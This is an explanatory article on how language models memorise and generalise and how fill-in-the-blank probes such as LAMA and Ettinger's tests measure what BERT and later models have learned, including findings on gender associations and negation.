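# Memorisation and generalisation in language models, and what fill-in-the-blank probes reveal

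## What do memorising and generalising mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a sentence that has a gap or breaks off, it works out how likely each possible word is to fill the missing place. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Most of what these programs can do with language comes from the text their developers trained them on, and researchers distinguish two ways a model can learn from it. A model memorises when it retains particular items, such as a line of verse or the date of a battle. It generalises when it correctly handles cases that were not in the training text, using a pattern or rule that the text showed only through examples.

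A language model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence, or it may have learned something from which the sentence follows. The completion is the same in both cases, so memorising and generalising are easy to confuse from the output alone.

### How a model comes by its probabilities

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The pieces can look arbitrary, as in an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), where a model reads DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. This helps explain why some models miscount its letters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT is an early and much-studied model from Google, and the version listed in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For every blank, BERT gives each token in its vocabulary a probability,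 and the probabilities sum to one.

A language model turns text into probabilities through a long series of calculations, using numbers called parameters, or weights. The same version of BERT has about 110 million of them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory in the field, reports that the largest models have trillions. Everything a model has learned is stored in these numbers, and it has no separate copy of the training text.

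A language model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The training software takes a stretch of text, withholds a token and computes the probability the model gives to that token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats the process with more text. The procedure does not itself favour rules over storage, because the penalty falls whether the parameters store a particular sentence or a pattern that predicts it.

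Developers use two versions of the task, and *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) illustrates them with the sentence "Dante was born in [Mask] in the year 1265." A masked model such as BERT learns to fill the gap from the words on both sides. A next-token model, the kind behind current chatbots, gets only "Dante was born in" and learns to predict what comes next. To write text, it chooses a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

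This training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also add more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and further training then steers it towards answers that people or other AI systems rate more highly. On one influential view, these stages add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style.

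Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The results for the models' internal representation of a text largely fit that view, but the models' answers changed a good deal. On average, post-training made the answers worse at separating German texts written by humans from those written by AI. It also fixed the poor answers that several base models had given when asked whether a negated statement was true. Even without post-training, an internal classifier, a small model trained to read information from a language model's internal activity, could tell whether the statement was true with accuracy at or near the maximum in every model.

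Post-training can also distort a model's probabilities. Base models are often well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers to which they give a probability of 70 per cent are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and less so afterwards. Researchers who use a model's probabilities therefore have to say which version of the model produced them.

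### Four grounds for a correct completion

Google PAIR's interactive essay *What Have Language Models Learned?* (2021) shows that BERT has had enough Shakespeare in its training text to fill the blank at the end of "To be or not to be, that is the ...". *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) points out that famous texts appear in any large training corpus, often several times. BERT probably fills this blank from a stored passage, which researchers call verbatim memorisation.

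The answer to "Dante was born in ...", by contrast, need not depend on any one sentence, since many differently worded sentences contain the fact that he was born in Florence. A model that has stored this fact should also give the right answer when the prompt's wording never occurred in training.

Google PAIR found that when BERT fills in a blank about someone's age, it predicts that people named Elsie are older than people named Lauren, and real Elsies are more likely to be older. BERT is using a statistical association between name and age rather than a fact about a particular Elsie, so its answer is sensible on average but wrong for a young Elsie.

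Finally, "4,718 + 2,956 = ...". That sum may never have appeared in the training text. A model that completes it with 7,674 has most likely applied some procedure for addition, that is, a rule. (The same could not be said of "2 + 2 = ...", which is common enough to be a stored passage.)

Stored passages and facts count as memorisation, and rules count as generalisation. Associations are harder to classify. They generalise in that they yield answers about people no text has mentioned, but those answers rest only on a tendency.

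A language model can produce the same completion for different reasons. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. The paper distinguishes recall of an exact fact from such shallow heuristics, from guesswork, and from ordinary text continuation where no fact is involved. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, note that a model can even reproduce a training sequence word for word because general regularities made it predictable. This complicates the use of extraction, the practice of getting a model to output training text, as evidence of storage.

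### Why a model needs both

Some facts can only be learned by memorising them, so memorisation is not always a failure to learn. A person's birth date can't be worked out from anything else about them, so a model must have stored it to know it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

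They also estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning is based on an estimator devised by Alan Turing: the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates the total probability of items not seen at all. Unseen birthdays follow no pattern a model could use, so a calibrated model that answers anyway will mostly be wrong, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), contrasts such arbitrary facts with systematic ones like arithmetic, where the same argument gives no reason to expect errors.

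Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes a more surprising argument: a learner has to memorise even if the only thing that counts is its accuracy on new cases. His setting is classification, where a program learns to attach labels to examples, such as "bird" to photographs. A label counts as memorised if the program gets it right after training on the full set, but would probably have got it wrong had that single example been missing. (This is not verbatim memorisation. The program retains the answer for a case, and perhaps nothing else about it.)

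Real data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones. Suppose that one kind of case appears exactly once in a training set of n examples. It may be an oddity that will almost never come up again, in which case memorising its label gains nothing. But it may also make up about one in n of all cases, and then the learner has only that example to use when such cases recur. One example is not enough to tell these situations apart. A learner that does not memorise oddities will therefore also miss the useful rare cases, which together make up a substantial share of all cases in a long-tailed distribution.

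Feldman calculates the added error from not fitting rare examples under Zipf's law, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds roughly 0.47/n to its expected error rate, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that does not fit these examples does about 7 percentage points worse. Feldman cites some supporting evidence from image classifiers trained with differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit the influence of any single example and so rule out this kind of memorisation. On one standard set of digit images, accuracy was 82.7 per cent with differential privacy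 and 92.8 per cent without it.

The premise of Feldman's theorem seems to hold for language. Words follow Zipf's law, and *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of grammar and meaning on rare words, found that models' scores drop sharply from frequent words to rare ones. It is less certain that the conclusion carries over, because the theorem concerns labels in a simplified model of data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether theoretical results of this type extend to typical datasets, and adds that memorising can do harm when many of the labels are wrong.

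Feldman's learner memorises in order to generalise. A language model has to generalise and also store facts that its users want for their own sake. For example, it can form "jumped" from "jump" by rule, but it has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce these two demands to a problem that they can solve mathematically.

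In their set-up, each training example is a list of random numbers x with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule. It is the sign of w · x, a weighted sum of the numbers that uses the same weights w for every example. For the remaining fraction, ε, a coin toss decides the label, and these examples are the "facts". The learner sees all the examples together without being told which are facts. It is then tested on both recalling the labels of the facts it has seen and applying the rule to new inputs. Scoring both makes the problem new, because if only performance on new inputs counted, the facts would just be noise in the data.

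A linear learner, which can only form weighted sums, cannot do well on both. If it found w exactly, it would get the coin-toss labels right only half the time, and any adjustment to fit them would make it follow the rule less closely. The main result is that learners with many more parameters can avoid this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse models that pass the input through a very large number of fixed random transformations and then fit a weighted sum to the results. The spare capacity can hold the facts while the part that tracks the rule stays largely intact. With a tenth of the labels random and the best arrangement for one standard training penalty, such a model recalls every fact and misjudges 20.8 per cent of new cases. The lowest error rate theoretically possible for rule learning alone is 20.1 per cent.

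There are still limits to how well a model can both memorise facts and learn a rule. Under another common penalty, the arrangement that is best for the rule loses some of the facts. The error on new cases also shrinks more slowly as the data grow than it would for an ideal rule learner. Four times the data roughly halves the error, while an ideal rule learner would cut it to a quarter.

These proofs cover models with fixed transformations, whereas real networks learn their own. So Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs while storing random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. In a two-layer network, the two tasks still conflicted somewhat. In a four-layer network, the setting with the best accuracy on new cats and dogs also reproduced every car's label. The experiment involves no language and does not show that depth was the cause, but it makes it hard to argue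 that storing arbitrary items must interfere with learning a rule.

### Testing on text the model has not seen

A model's accuracy on its training data is weak evidence of whether it has memorised or generalised. Feldman notes that standard image networks reach over 90 per cent accuracy on a large training set with completely random labels, which they can only do by memorising the labels. The basic test of generalisation is therefore to train a model on part of the data and score it on the rest, where memorised answers don't directly help.

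A small artificial language allows a clean test of generalisation. Wang and colleagues invented one in which any of 50 "M" words may precede any of 50 "N" words, making 2,500 possible pairs. Each pair occurred once in their data, and they withheld a tenth of the data for testing. The training data therefore contained every word in the test pairs but none of the pairs themselves. Even their smallest model learned to assign nearly all its probability to N words after an M word, which it could not have done by reproducing memorised pairs.

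For a model trained on much of the public web, holding data back is far harder. A test question may have been online for years, along with its answer, and outsiders usually cannot check whether it was in the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. Thirty-seven met the study's standard for disclosing the size of their training data. None met it for disclosing the overlap between training data and tests, though some reported partial checks on chosen benchmarks. Some developers publish the data itself. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, describes a family of models whose training datasets can all be downloaded. Outsiders can then search the data for test questions, but a search for exact matches can miss a good deal, because models can also assemble a memory from several passages that only partly overlap,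 which Gan and colleagues call "mosaic memory".

Another approach is to test a model on text that cannot have been in its training data. Laubrock used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model of 13 billion parameters only on English text from before 1931, so that everything later would be new to it. They then showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language created decades after that cut-off. The model could write only one-line programs and make small changes to the examples. In one case, they gave it a function that shifts each letter of a message five places forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift. The model did far worse than a counterpart trained on the modern web, but it could not have copied that answer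 from a programming manual. However, some later text had got past a filter for anachronisms and into the training data, and the model could give details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

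## How does a fill-in-the-blank probe work?

A fill-in-the-blank probe, or cloze, is a sentence with a missing word. Researchers use it to see which words a model assigns a high probability in the blank. They then change one word of the sentence and infer what the model has learned about that word from how the probabilities shift. This requires no access to the training data, which outsiders often lack.

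### One blank, step by step

In a probe such as "In Texas, they like to buy _.", a program splits the sentence into tokens and puts a special mask token in the gap. Masked models are trained on text containing the same token, so the probe repeats a task from their training. According to a University of Arizona lecture, the training software for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, selects 15 per cent of the tokens in a text. It masks 80 per cent of these, swaps 10 per cent for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

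BERT then computes a score, z, for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^z(token) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The researcher sorts the tokens by probability, reads the top of the list, and repeats the procedure with "New York" in place of "Texas". dzlab (2022), a programming blog, does the whole calculation for one sentence in about ten lines of code. Small choices in the set-up can matter. For example, Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, put a full stop after each blank because BERT might otherwise treat the gap as the start of a longer phrase.

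A common way to compare two probabilities is the log ratio, log₂(p₁/p₂), which is measured in bits. Each bit represents a doubling of the ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that BERT fills the blank in "The doctor performed CPR even though _ knew it was too late" with "he" at a probability of 0.60 and "she" at 0.15. The ratio is 4, or two doublings, so the log ratio is 2 bits. If changing "doctor" to "nurse" makes the probabilities 0.10 for "he" and 0.80 for "she", the ratio becomes 1/8 and the log ratio −3 bits. The change has shifted the log ratio by 5 bits toward "she".

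Subtracting probabilities would miss much of what a probe can show, because most words have tiny probabilities in any given blank. If "cattle" has a probability of 0.001 in the New York sentence and 0.008 in the Texas one (again, invented figures), the difference is only 0.007, but the word is eight times as likely in the Texas sentence. The log ratio, 3 bits, captures this increase. But it can also be large for words the model would almost never produce, so it helps to look at the probabilities too.

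A chart can show both. dzlab plots each word as a point on logarithmic scales, with its probability in one sentence on the horizontal axis and in the other on the vertical axis. Words that are equally likely in the two sentences fall on the diagonal, and words with larger log ratios, in either direction, lie further from it. However, dzlab's code only plots words that are among the 200 most likely in both sentences, so it may leave out some of the words whose probabilities differ most.

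### What BERT predicts about places, names and jobs

Google PAIR's essay *What Have Language Models Learned?*, by Adam Pearce, lets readers run such comparisons themselves on a large version of BERT trained on Wikipedia and books. The purchases BERT predicts as most likely include cattle and horses for Texas, and clothes, books and art for New York. According to the code published for the essay (Google, 2021), BERT also associates oil, cotton and land more with Texas, and pictures and perfume more with New York. dzlab ran the same sentences on a smaller BERT and also found cattle for Texas and books and clothes for New York.

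These predictions show that BERT associates "Texas" with "cattle", but not how it learned to do so. Its training text may have contained statements about what Texans buy, or just mentioned Texas and cattle in the same passages. The essay also gives no sales figures to compare the predictions with.

The essay does compare BERT's predictions about names with the real world. The sentences "Elsie was born in the year of _" and "Lauren was born in the year of _" produce the age difference described earlier. BERT favours salesman, carpenter and mechanic for "Jim worked as a _", and nurse, secretary and model for "Jane worked as a _". Women hold a larger share of the jobs that BERT associates with feminine names, so these associations are broadly accurate about groups.

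They can still cause harm when software applies them to individuals. Developers use BERT's internal representations in other programs, and Google PAIR gives the example of recruitment software that assumes doctors are men. In the sentence about CPR, BERT associates "he" with the doctor and "she" with the nurse. A retrained version called Zari gives the two pronouns equal probability in both cases.

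One limit of the method is that a word's probability in a blank depends partly on how often people write it, whatever the sentence is about. BERT's top predictions for the birth-year sentences include 1800, 1900 and 2000. People are no more likely to be born in those years, but round numbers are more common in books and Wikipedia articles. Comparing two sentences reduces this problem. If the popularity of "1900" raises its probability for Elsie and Lauren alike, the effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

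### The gap between "he" and "she" from 1908 to 2018

Google PAIR also tested whether BERT had picked up a historical trend. The template was "In [1908|2018], [he|she] was employed as a _", which gives four sentences. For each job, one can calculate the gap between the pronouns in a given year:

gap(job, year) = log₂ p(job | "he", year) − log₂ p(job | "she", year)

A positive gap means the job is more likely after "he". The difference between the gaps for 1908 and 2018 should show how far BERT associates each job with a change over time.

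The gap shrank, as expected over a century when many occupations opened to women, but it shrank by about the same amount for every job. Real occupations changed much less evenly, and some, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female. BERT seems to have learned to associate recent years with smaller differences between men and women, without learning the history of particular jobs.

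The essay suggests three possible causes, including a lack of training data and the size of the model. To learn when women became the majority in accounting, a model needs text that connects the job, the period and the sex of the people doing it, and Wikipedia and books may contain too little of this for most occupations. The large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, according to Ettinger, which may be too few to store a separate trend for each job as well as everything else that helps to predict words.

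The remaining explanation is that the probe is too coarse. BERT may contain more about the history of accounting than this one sentence draws out, since the year is a small cue at the start and could affect all the job words in much the same way. Google PAIR notes that models of this kind can become expert at trivia with a little focused training, which makes this explanation plausible, but the essay does not test which of the three is right. A shortage of data or parameters would mean that the model lacks the knowledge, while a coarse probe would mean only that the test failed to find it.

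Another problem with comparing the gap to real employment is that a gap of zero need not mean that a job is evenly split between men and women. The gap compares how likely a man and a woman are to be accountants, but the share of accountants who are men also depends on how many men and women work. Suppose that 2 per cent of working men and 2 per cent of working women are accountants, and that men make up 80 per cent of the workforce. The gap would be zero, but 80 per cent of accountants would be men.

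Google PAIR suggests that the trend could be used to weaken unwanted associations without retraining the model, by putting a recent year at the start of a sentence. But this would not help with gender-neutral pronouns, and it might strengthen other associations.

### Tests borrowed from experiments on people

The PAIR essay is meant for exploration, and a reader who tries enough sentences will find some striking results by chance. Ettinger had already worked more systematically, using sentences that psychologists had designed for experiments on people. The psychologists had measured each word's cloze probability, which is the share of people who choose that word to fill a blank. They had also measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which tends to reflect how unexpected the word is.

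Ettinger chose sentences for which these two measures give different results. People who have time to think use all the information in the sentence, but their fast brain response reflects only some of it. The sentences should therefore also be hard for a model that relies on superficial cues.

One set tests common sense. In one item, a man complains that a woman's kiss has left a red mark on his face that won't come off, and he asks her "to stop wearing that _". People expect "lipstick". The test checks whether BERT predicts this word and gives it a higher probability than "mascara" or "bracelet". Another set reverses who does what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had _", but a poor one when the customer and the waitress swap places. The last set pairs simple statements such as "A robin is a _" with their negations, and compares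 the probabilities BERT gives to "bird" and "tree".

The results for the larger BERT were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top five | Good completion more likely than bad | More likely by over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 35.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| Role reversal | 13.6 | 37.5 | 86.4 | 43.2 |
| Category, affirmative | 44.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
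| Category, negated | not scored | not scored | 0 | 0 |

BERT always gave "bird" more probability than "tree" after "A robin is a", and it did exactly the same after "A robin is not a". It had a strong association between robins and birds, but in these sentences "not" did not reverse it. (When the right category failed to come first in the affirmative sentences, it was because BERT had repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy".)

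However, the larger BERT gave the true ending more probability in every one of the more natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very _", where the choice was between "easy" and "difficult". It never did so in less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very _". Ettinger thinks this is probably because statements like the one about smokers are more frequent in the training text. If so, BERT handled negation correctly where its training text contained similar statements, but had not learned a general rule for what "not" does.

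Ettinger also altered the common-sense items to find out which words BERT was using. When she shuffled the words of the first sentence, the larger BERT ranked the expected word first on 17.4 per cent of items, down from 35.3 per cent. Cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the blank had a similar effect, and doing both reduced the score to 10 per cent. So BERT was making some use of word order and the wider context. But many of the items it still got right contained a giveaway, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess, so an association between two words may have been enough to fill the blank.

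In one item that BERT failed, a man wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. The expected word is "saw". BERT's top predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". Most of these are things someone might borrow, but none would help him cut lumber.

The last column of the table needs careful interpretation because its fixed margin of 0.01 penalises the model on blanks where it spreads its probability over many words. A good completion with a probability of 0.008 would fail the test against a bad one with 0.0001, although it is 80 times as likely. Ettinger introduced the margin because people distinguish the completions very sharply. On the common-sense items, the good completion has an average cloze probability about 0.74 higher than the bad one. The test sets are also small, with only 34 passages in the common-sense set, and Ettinger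 cautions that different wordings might give different results.

### Blanks in next-token models

Ettinger's blanks all come at the end of the sentence, so they also work with next-token models, which only use the words before the gap. A researcher can give the model "In Texas, they like to buy" and read the probabilities for the next token, or let the model continue the text. Google PAIR reports that GPT-3, an early next-token model from OpenAI, typically completed "Two Muslims walked into a ..." with descriptions of violence.

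A blank before the end of a sentence is harder for a next-token model. The PAIR essay includes "_ flavored ice cream is revolting", which BERT can fill using the words to the right of the blank. A next-token model would have to predict the flavour before reaching any of those words. The usual solution is to write out the whole sentence once for each candidate word and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the complete sentences.

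*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses this approach to test factual knowledge. The probability a next-token model gives a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives the successive tokens, and the sentence's log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. In the paper's illustration, the scores for "The capital of Uganda is ..." are −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. Kampala has the highest (least negative) score, so it is the model's answer, which is correct. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the sentence with Kampala is about two and a half times as probable as the one with Bandar Seri Begawan (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5).

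Scoring whole sentences also makes it possible to include answers of any length and to compare models that split words differently. In a masked model, a single mask token can only stand for one token, and many names consist of several. One version of BERT has "Togo" as one token, while another splits it into "To" and "go". Wiland and colleagues found that a single-token test would have to leave out about 30 per cent of 194 country names for the two versions of BERT and 88 per cent for RoBERTa. LAMA, an early test of factual knowledge, is limited to single-token answers.

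Masked models do not process text from left to right, so their sentence scores need a different calculation. The simplest method masks each token in turn, leaves the others visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. This gives words of several tokens too high a score. If "Togo" is split into "To" and "go", for example, "To" is easy to predict while "go" is visible. Wiland and colleagues use a correction by Kauf and Ivanova, which also masks any later tokens of the same word. The resulting "pseudo-log-likelihood" is useful for ranking sentences, but it is not the logarithm of a true probability.

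When a probe scores a fixed list of candidates, some correct answers can come from chance. With four options, random choice is right a quarter of the time. The top-ranked answer may also be one the model would almost never produce without the list, so a correct ranking is weaker evidence that the model has learned the fact than a correct answer to an open blank. Long names also tend to be at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, though the later tokens of a name are often almost certain once the first is in place.

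### When a company hides the probabilities

All these methods require access to the model's probabilities. Researchers can run open models themselves and read the probabilities directly. Commercial models usually run on the company's computers, so outsiders see only what the company's interface returns.

One alternative is to ask the model in words. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two approaches in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model handles subject-verb agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Asking also requires the model to report on its own predictions, which it may do badly even if the predictions are good.

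Hu and Levy tested six models on predicting the last word of a sentence, judging which of two endings was more plausible, and judging grammar. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking them questions in words, or better. Results from the two methods also agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. A model that answers a question about grammar wrongly may therefore still have learned the grammar. The models are now old, and none was a chatbot in the current sense, so the size of the effect may well be different today, but having a probability is still different from reporting it.

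OpenAI stopped giving out the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and access to log-probabilities from its later models has been inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Every model tested returned the probability of the token it had generated. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives for each position, but requests for two or more alternatives from the others produced server errors. One user later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its smaller version. The thread also quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

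A short list of alternatives may be enough to compare "he" with "she", but it is of little use for "cattle" if that word has a probability of 0.001 and is missing from the list. The researcher could instead run the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers, but rare words require many runs. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 occurrences of the word, which means about 100,000 runs.

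An answer's probability is harder to measure when a model writes out its thinking first. The probability then depends on that thinking, which can differ from run to run. Even with full access to the model, a single run gives only the answer's probability after one line of thinking. Getting the overall probability would require averaging over all the lines of thinking the model might have produced.

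### Tools for exploring predictions

Several interactive tools let people try probes without writing code. The simplest is a browser applet from Adam Mickiewicz University. The user clicks on a character to mask it, and the applet shows the eight most likely replacements with their probabilities. Its small model was trained only on Shakespeare and predicts characters instead of words. The correct character is among the model's top five predictions for 86 per cent of masked characters in passages that were not in its training data.

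Students in a spring 2026 course at Calvin University use a web page called Language Model Internals to inspect a next-token model's probabilities for each next token and compute the log-probability of a whole sequence. Columbia University's *TokenProbe* also displays a model's token predictions as it writes. Coscia and Endert (2024) built a visual tool for researchers that compares the predictions of BERT-type models across many fill-in-the-blank sentences at once. They argue that automatic benchmarks don't let researchers use their expertise and intuition to decide what to test.

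These tools show what a model predicts, but not whether the words come from its training text. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes the full training data of its Olmo models, built OLMoTrace to help with that. The tool searches for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the training data, which for one Olmo 2 model came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It also works with the later Olmo 3 models on Ai2's public website (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

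The search is fast, taking about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, because the developers sort the training text in advance. The sorted text works like a dictionary, with an entry for the text that begins at each token. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would fall in this order and checks the entries on either side. It repeats this from every position in the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten source documents for each.

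In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. In another, the model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. This match does not show that the model copied the step, because there are few ways to write out a short calculation and a model that worked it out afresh could easily produce the same line.

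Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a match caused an answer. The absence of a match also proves little, since a model may have learned a fact from differently worded sentences. Influence functions more directly estimate how much each training document shaped a particular answer. Liu and colleagues thought they required too much computation to apply to trillions of tokens, but researchers can use them on a smaller scale. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used such estimates to study which kinds of training text contribute to a model's answers about people's beliefs, emotions and intentions.

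## How many facts can fill-in-the-blank tests draw out of a model?

One blank can show whether a model favours "Florence" after "Dante was born in". Thousands of blanks covering many kinds of fact let researchers estimate how much a model has learned about the world. Most later work builds on LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict words could do part of the job of a knowledge base, which is a database of facts in a fixed format, such as Wikidata.

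### From a database entry to a blank

LAMA treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote a single template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". A program inserts the subject, masks the object, and has the model rank candidate words for the blank. The main score is precision at one (P@1), which is the share of blanks where the model ranks the correct word first. If a subject has several recorded answers, the program removes all but the one being tested before ranking, so that the others cannot lower its rank.

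Every answer is a single token, because longer answers require extra settings that would themselves affect the score. The six models in the study also had to choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, which all their vocabularies shared. Otherwise BERT, with about 30,000 tokens to choose from, would have had an easier task than ELMo, with about 800,000.

The facts came from four sources:

- T-REx supplied 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as capitals and official languages.
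- Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts from Wikipedia about where and when people were born and where they died.
- ConceptNet supplied 11,458 pieces of common sense, such as that ravens can fly. Here the researchers masked a word in an existing sentence instead of writing a template.
- SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, supplied 305 questions, which they rewrote as statements ("The theory of relativity was developed by _").

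Petroni and colleagues compared the models with simpler ways of getting the answers. One baseline always gave the answer that appeared most often for the relation in the test itself. Another was a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and pulls out triples. They gave it sentences known to state the tested facts, and in the more generous version they also helped it match names to the right people and places. For the SQuAD questions, they compared the models with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and reads the articles it finds.

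### What BERT got right

The larger BERT did best overall. Its P@1 scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Facts | BERT-large | Commonest answer | System reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 22.03 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 74.5 | 1.78 | 10.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 34.2 | 23.85 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 24.3 | 21.95 | 36.7 |
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| ConceptNet | 19.2 | 4.8 | not tested |
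| SQuAD | 17.4 | not tested | 37.5 |

BERT nearly matched the relation extractor on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE, although the extractor was given the relevant sentences and BERT had only its parameters. DrQA was far ahead of BERT on SQuAD, but the gap was much smaller when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted, with DrQA at 63.5 per cent and BERT at 57.1.

BERT's scores on each type of relation are more informative than its overall score. In a one-to-one relation, such as countries and their capitals, each subject has its own object. Guessing the same city every time would almost never work, so BERT's score of 74.5 per cent on these relations is good evidence that it had learned particular pairs. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object, as many places share a continent, and BERT's lead over always guessing the most common answer falls to about 10 points. In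 many-to-many relations, such as which countries border each other, the lead is only about 2 points.

Only two of the 41 relations are one-to-one, but they account for a good part of BERT's overall lead. Without them, its average would be about 30 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. BERT did no better than this baseline on dates of birth, scoring 1.4 per cent to the baseline's 1.9.

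### Near misses and the lower bound

Many of BERT's errors were close. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in _", it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, giving each a probability of about 17 per cent. For "English bulldog is a subclass of _", its first choice was "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". It placed the origin of *The Sharon Cuneta Show* in Manila, but the expected answer was the Philippines. All three count as wrong under P@1. Across T-REx, the right answer was among BERT's top ten predictions about 60 per cent of the time, and among its top hundred about 80 per cent of the time.

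Petroni and colleagues argue that a LAMA score is a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains, because a different template might have brought out more facts. They compare this to a database that stores a fact under "works-for", where a search for "is-working-for" finds nothing.

Later work supports the claim that a prompt's wording affects how many facts it draws out. Safavi and Koutra's (2021) review of the field, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describes how researchers raised the lower bound on the number of facts a model holds by using automatic methods to find better prompts, some of them ungrammatical. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, put the best result from such methods at 48.6 per cent. However, a method that tunes prompts on example facts can also learn which answers are common in the test, so some of the gain may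 not come from facts the model holds.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured the effect of wording on a much larger scale. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. With variant names for the subjects, this produced about 6.5 million prompts. The table gives the percentage of facts that two models got right with an average wording, with the best wording for each relation, and with the best wording for each fact. The version of BERT used was trained to predict whole words.

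| Model | Average | Best per relation | Best per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction only | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, with four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

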